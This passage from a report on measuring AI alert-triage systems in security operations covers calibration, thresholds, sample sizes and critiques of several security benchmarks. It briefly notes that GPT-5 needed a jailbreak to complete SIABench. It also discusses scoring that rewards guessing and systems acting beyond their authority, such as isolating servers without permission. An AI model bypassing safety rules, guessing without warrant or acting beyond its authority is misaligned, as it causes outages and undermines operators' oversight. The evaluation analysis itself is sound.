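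| Score | As stated | With the 99% corrected to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0029 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0127 | 0.0119 |
| Log loss | 0.069 | 0.062 |

Correcting the error would completely change what the SOC should do with those 100 machines, yet it improves the Brier score by only 0.0008.

The Brier score changes so little because it covers every possible threshold. Suppose a needless isolation carries a loss of *t* and a missed attack a loss of 1 − *t*. If the only choices are to isolate or ignore, the correct threshold is then *t*. A harmless alert rated *p* adds a loss of *t* at every threshold below *p*, which averages *p*²/2 over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An attack rated *p* averages (1 − *p*)²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss over all thresholds, weighted equally. That average is of little use to a SOC that isolates servers above 91%, because performance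 at 40% counts just as much.

### How bins change the result

Bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the system rates 100 alerts at 85%, of which 97 are attacks, and another 100 at 97%, of which 85 are attacks. A bin from 80% to 100% has an average stated probability of 91% and an observed frequency of 91%, so its calibration error is zero. Splitting the bin at 90% reveals an error of 12 points in each half. With a threshold of 91%, the SOC would isolate the machines in the second group, which has fewer attacks, and ask analysts about those in the first.

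Some tools give each bin the same number of alerts instead of the same width. With ten such bins, the 100 alerts rated at 99% in the first example share a bin with 900 rated at 1%. The ECE is still 0.0029, but a chart of the bins would show a stated probability of 10.8% against an observed 7.9%, and no point near 99%.

Narrower bins have the opposite problem, because they hold fewer alerts and chance alone creates larger gaps. If a system is perfectly calibrated at 90%, a bin of 10 alerts will still show a gap of about 7 points on average. With 1,000 alerts, the average gap is less than 1 point. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same bins and similar numbers of alerts.

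### Measuring around the threshold

It is more useful to check the alerts just above and just below the threshold. In a hypothetical test on production servers, the system rates 120 alerts between 91% and 95%, and 98 of them are attacks. The attack rate is therefore 82%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 88%. Even the top of that interval is below the 91% that justifies isolating a server, so the threshold is too low. The alerts just below the threshold can show whether it is too high. If 96% of them were attacks, the SOC would be asking analysts about servers it should isolate immediately.

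This check works even when the stated probabilities are wrong, because it finds the score, perhaps 97%, at which the observed frequency passes 91%. The SOC also needs precision and recall for everything above the threshold. It should mark its chosen threshold on the risk–coverage curve.

The value of a threshold also depends on the costs, which people may disagree about. If a missed attack costs *R* times as much as a needless isolation, the total cost, counted in needless isolations, is

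needless isolations + *R* × missed attacks.

The table compares two invented systems on the same 10,000 alerts, of which 169 are attacks. System A, from the first example, isolates 100 machines, 70 of them correctly. System B isolates 60, 58 of them correctly.

| Policy | *R* = 0.5 | *R* = 1 | *R* = 5 | *R* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 79.5 | 129 | 525 | 2,010 |
| System B | 57.5 | 113 | 557 | 2,222 |
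| Isolate nothing | 84.5 | 169 | 845 | 3,380 |

With the costs used in earlier examples, *R* is 0.5 for the production server and 20 for the laptop. System A is better for laptops but barely improves on doing nothing for servers, where System B is better. The two systems cost the same when *R* is about 2.3. If every plausible estimate of *R* is above 3, the SOC can choose System A without agreeing on an exact value.

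### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a system has isolated some machines without a single mistake. If its true precision is *q*, the chance of no mistakes in *n* independent cases is *q*ⁿ. To claim a precision of at least *q* with 95% confidence, the SOC needs that chance to be 5% or less, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*q*).

The first column of results below follows from this formula, and the others allow for mistakes.

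| Precision to support | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good system can easily fail such a small test. A system with a true precision of 99.5% has only a 47% chance of handling 149 cases without a mistake. A SOC that wants to confirm a 98% target should therefore plan for several hundred cases.

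In the earlier cost example, the system should close an alert only if the probability of an attack is below 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that attacks make up less than 0.6% of closures, the SOC would have to investigate 498 randomly chosen closures and find no attacks.

### Count incidents

The formula assumes independent cases, but if one worm triggers 149 alerts, the system may get all of them right for the same reason. A rough correction divides the number of alerts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of alerts per incident and ρ is the correlation between results within an incident. With 300 alerts from 30 incidents and an invented correlation of 0.6, the SOC has the equivalent of about 47 independent cases. The correlation is hard to estimate, so it is safer to count incidents instead of alerts, and to count an incident as a mistake if the system needlessly isolated anything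 during it.

Harmless activity also comes in groups. If a software update makes the system isolate 200 servers, that counts as one mistake in the sample size but 200 outages in the cost. A confidence interval for the cost should come from resampling whole incidents.

The same problem affects benchmarks. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on searching a fictional company's logs to answer questions about attacks. Its 589 test questions come from only eight simulated attacks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 out of 1, with scores ranging from 0.49 on one attack to 0.83 on another. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval around that average would be at most ±0.04. Treating the eight attacks as the sample widens it to about ±0.11 (both calculated). GPT-5.1 came second with 0.582 and did better than Claude on three attacks, so a different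 set of attacks could easily reverse their order.

### Splitting the data

A single precision figure can hide large differences between actions, machines and customers. In SIR-Bench, the Amazon test described earlier, the company's agent correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms overall. Begimher and colleagues report 82.7% for misconfigured systems but only 47.8% for malicious files, where the available logs did not show what happened inside a machine. (The category figures imply about 100 accepted false alarms, while the total is given as 85, so they don't fully agree.)

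Checking each combination of customer, machine type and action separately leaves few incidents for each. Suppose a company monitors ten customers, each with four types of machine, and its AI system can take three actions, which makes 120 combinations. Supporting 98% precision for every combination would take 17,880 incidents in total without a mistake, and 99.9% would take 359,400. If the company has 6,000 reviewed incidents, it has an average of 50 per combination. Fifty incidents without a mistake support a precision of only about 94%, and some combinations, such as isolating a small customer's domain controller, may have no incidents at all.

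Across 120 tests, some combinations can also pass by luck. If every combination had a precision just below 98% and the company had enough cases to test each one, about six would pass. The company can pool combinations it has good reason to think are alike, such as laptops at similar customers. It should test the most damaging actions separately and keep human approval for any that lack enough cases.

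### Choosing a threshold and testing it

A SOC can always get a precision of 100% on past data by setting the threshold just above its highest-scoring mistake. More generally, the best of many options on one dataset usually looks better than it is. Suppose a SOC tests 20 combinations of prompt and threshold, each of which has a true precision of 95% and isolates 100 machines in the test. Each has a 12% chance of making two mistakes or fewer and so appearing to meet a 98% target. If the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will appear to meet it. Thresholds tested on the same alerts share most of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

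Benchmark designers make similar choices. Begimher and colleagues used the overlap in wording to decide whether an agent's finding matched the answer key. They tried different cutoffs for the overlap, kept the one that agreed best with human reviewers, and reported that agreement, 91.3%, as evidence that the scoring works. Choosing the cutoff this way exaggerates the agreement, though probably only slightly, since they had only one cutoff to choose. Testing it on fresh human labels would have shown by how much.

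The SOC should choose its threshold on data from one period and test it on data from a later one. If the SOC adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, the test period has become tuning data, and the SOC needs a new period for testing. An incident that spans both periods should count in only one. CrowdStrike's researchers found the fall in benign precision because they had kept a later week for testing.

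A SOC with too little data to test its chosen threshold on a separate period can require stronger evidence instead. If it divides the permitted 5% chance of error among 20 candidate thresholds, the number of error-free cases needed to support a 98% claim rises from 149 to 297. This protects against choosing a threshold that performed well by chance, but not against drift.

### SIABench's alerts

Public benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but most can't help a SOC set a threshold. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, which includes a test of alert triage. The model receives one alert and a recording of the network traffic around it, and must classify the alert as a true or false positive. The test uses 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts from one public dataset, and 5 attacks and 30 harmless alerts from another.

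| Model | Attacks found, of 50 | Harmless recognised, of 50 | Attacks found, of 5 | Harmless recognised, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5's 98% accuracy on the first set doesn't establish that it is good enough for automatic action. It made no mistakes on the 50 harmless alerts, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%. In a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks, its precision could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to 100% (calculated). The second set provides almost no information about missed attacks, since all four models found four of the five, and a recall of 4 in 5 has a 95% interval of about 28% to 99%. Closing every alert in that set would be 86% accurate, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

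The models also give only a verdict, without a probability to which a threshold could be applied. GPT-5 needed a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety rules, to complete every scenario in the benchmark, so its results may differ from those of an ordinary deployment.

### Whether benchmarks reward restraint

Wrong answers and missing answers need separate counts because a SOC would much rather receive an unfinished case than a wrong answer. Another part of SIABench, which has 229 questions about 25 attacks, shows the difference. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner failed on fairly similar shares of the questions, 45.4% and 51.5%. But GPT-4o left 25.8% unanswered and got 19.2% wrong, while DeepSeek-Reasoner got 43.2% wrong. Of the answers each model gave, about 26% of GPT-4o's and 47% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's were wrong (calculated). GPT-4o usually stopped after four or five failed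 attempts, so its missing answers may reflect trouble with the tools more than a reliable response to uncertainty.

Ravikumar argues that benchmarks should score correct, wrong and declined answers separately and also report ECE and the Brier score. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty, a model should always guess. Matching the production server's 91% threshold would require a penalty of about 10 points.

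CyberSOCEval, a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), has no such penalty. Its multiple-choice questions can have several correct options, and a model has to select all of them and nothing else. Models answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of those about threat reports. Deason, Bali and colleagues acknowledge that this format doesn't test whether a model can decide when to act, and they warn against treating the scores as predictions of performance in a real SOC.

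ExCyTIn-Bench rewards guessing more directly. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one can earn 0.4 if it contains the previous clue in the investigation. Partial credit makes sense for measuring progress, but answering never lowers a model's score. ALERT-BENCH lets an agent escalate an alert, but doesn't distinguish escalating because the alert is an attack from escalating because the agent can't tell.

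Benchmarks that include response actions are more relevant to containment. OpenSec counts wrong containments. In Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's tests of StateFence, one unsafe action fails the whole case, even if the system also proposes a correct one. This rule is stricter than subtracting points and suits actions that can cause an outage. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* proposes scoring the list of containment actions separately from the list of computers, accounts and networks they affect, which could reveal a correct action aimed at the wrong machine.

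The security company Elastic describes a test in which AI agents use live tools and open real cases and chat channels. An answer without the tool calls needed to support it can score at most 6 out of 10, however plausible it sounds. This discourages unsupported verdicts, but all 21 prompts concern one simulated intrusion. Escalating is the right answer even when a prompt warns against escalating harmless activity, so the test can't measure whether a model would hold back when nothing is wrong. Elastic reports that the best model varies by task, but each kind of task has only three prompts, so chance could explain some of the variation.

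### A comparison from industrial plants

Industrial control has a similar problem, because an AI system can identify a fault correctly and still recommend a dangerous fix. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose a way to judge the recommended action separately from the diagnosis. Each recommendation must pass five checks:

- The record is complete.
- The evidence is valid.
- The system understands the hazard well enough to justify the action.
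- The action is within its authority and follows procedure.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A recommendation that fails any check gets no overall score, so a good explanation can't make up for an unsafe action.

The framework accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as correct actions when the evidence or the system's authority is insufficient. In one distillation-column case, the system lacks the authority to adjust the equipment and has to escalate. A SOC benchmark could similarly fail a system that spots a real attack but isolates a server without permission. The framework also fixes in advance the period over which it checks for harm, so a system can't pass by ignoring damage that appears later.

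Leaving failed recommendations out of the ranking can itself mislead, because a system with one excellent recommendation and nine dangerous ones could have the best average among those that passed. Misra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting passes and failures at each check, along with calibration and selective risk. Their paper proposes a scoring method but does not yet show how well any model performs. It contains no model results and no separate set of test cases, and the same team wrote both plant profiles.

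### What to report

The table lists what a SOC or vendor should publish with any claim about a threshold. The example is an invented test of automatic isolation on production servers, with each incident counted once.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Base rate | About 4% of 10,000 incidents were attacks, estimated from reviews and an audit |
| Time split | Threshold chosen on eight weeks of data and tested once on the next four |
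| Threshold | Isolate above 91%, close below 0.6%, otherwise ask an analyst |
| How it was chosen | From estimated costs, after comparing 12 options on the earlier data |
| Precision and interval | 237 of 240 isolations were of servers under attack: 98.8% (95% interval 96.4% to 99.7%) |
| Coverage | 240 isolated automatically, 700 sent to analysts, 9,060 closed |
| Errors by action | 3 harmless servers isolated; 5 real attacks where the SOC should have disabled an account instead |
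| Audit method | 600 random closures reviewed without the AI's verdict; 1 was an attack, which implies about 15 missed attacks (95% interval 1 to 84) |
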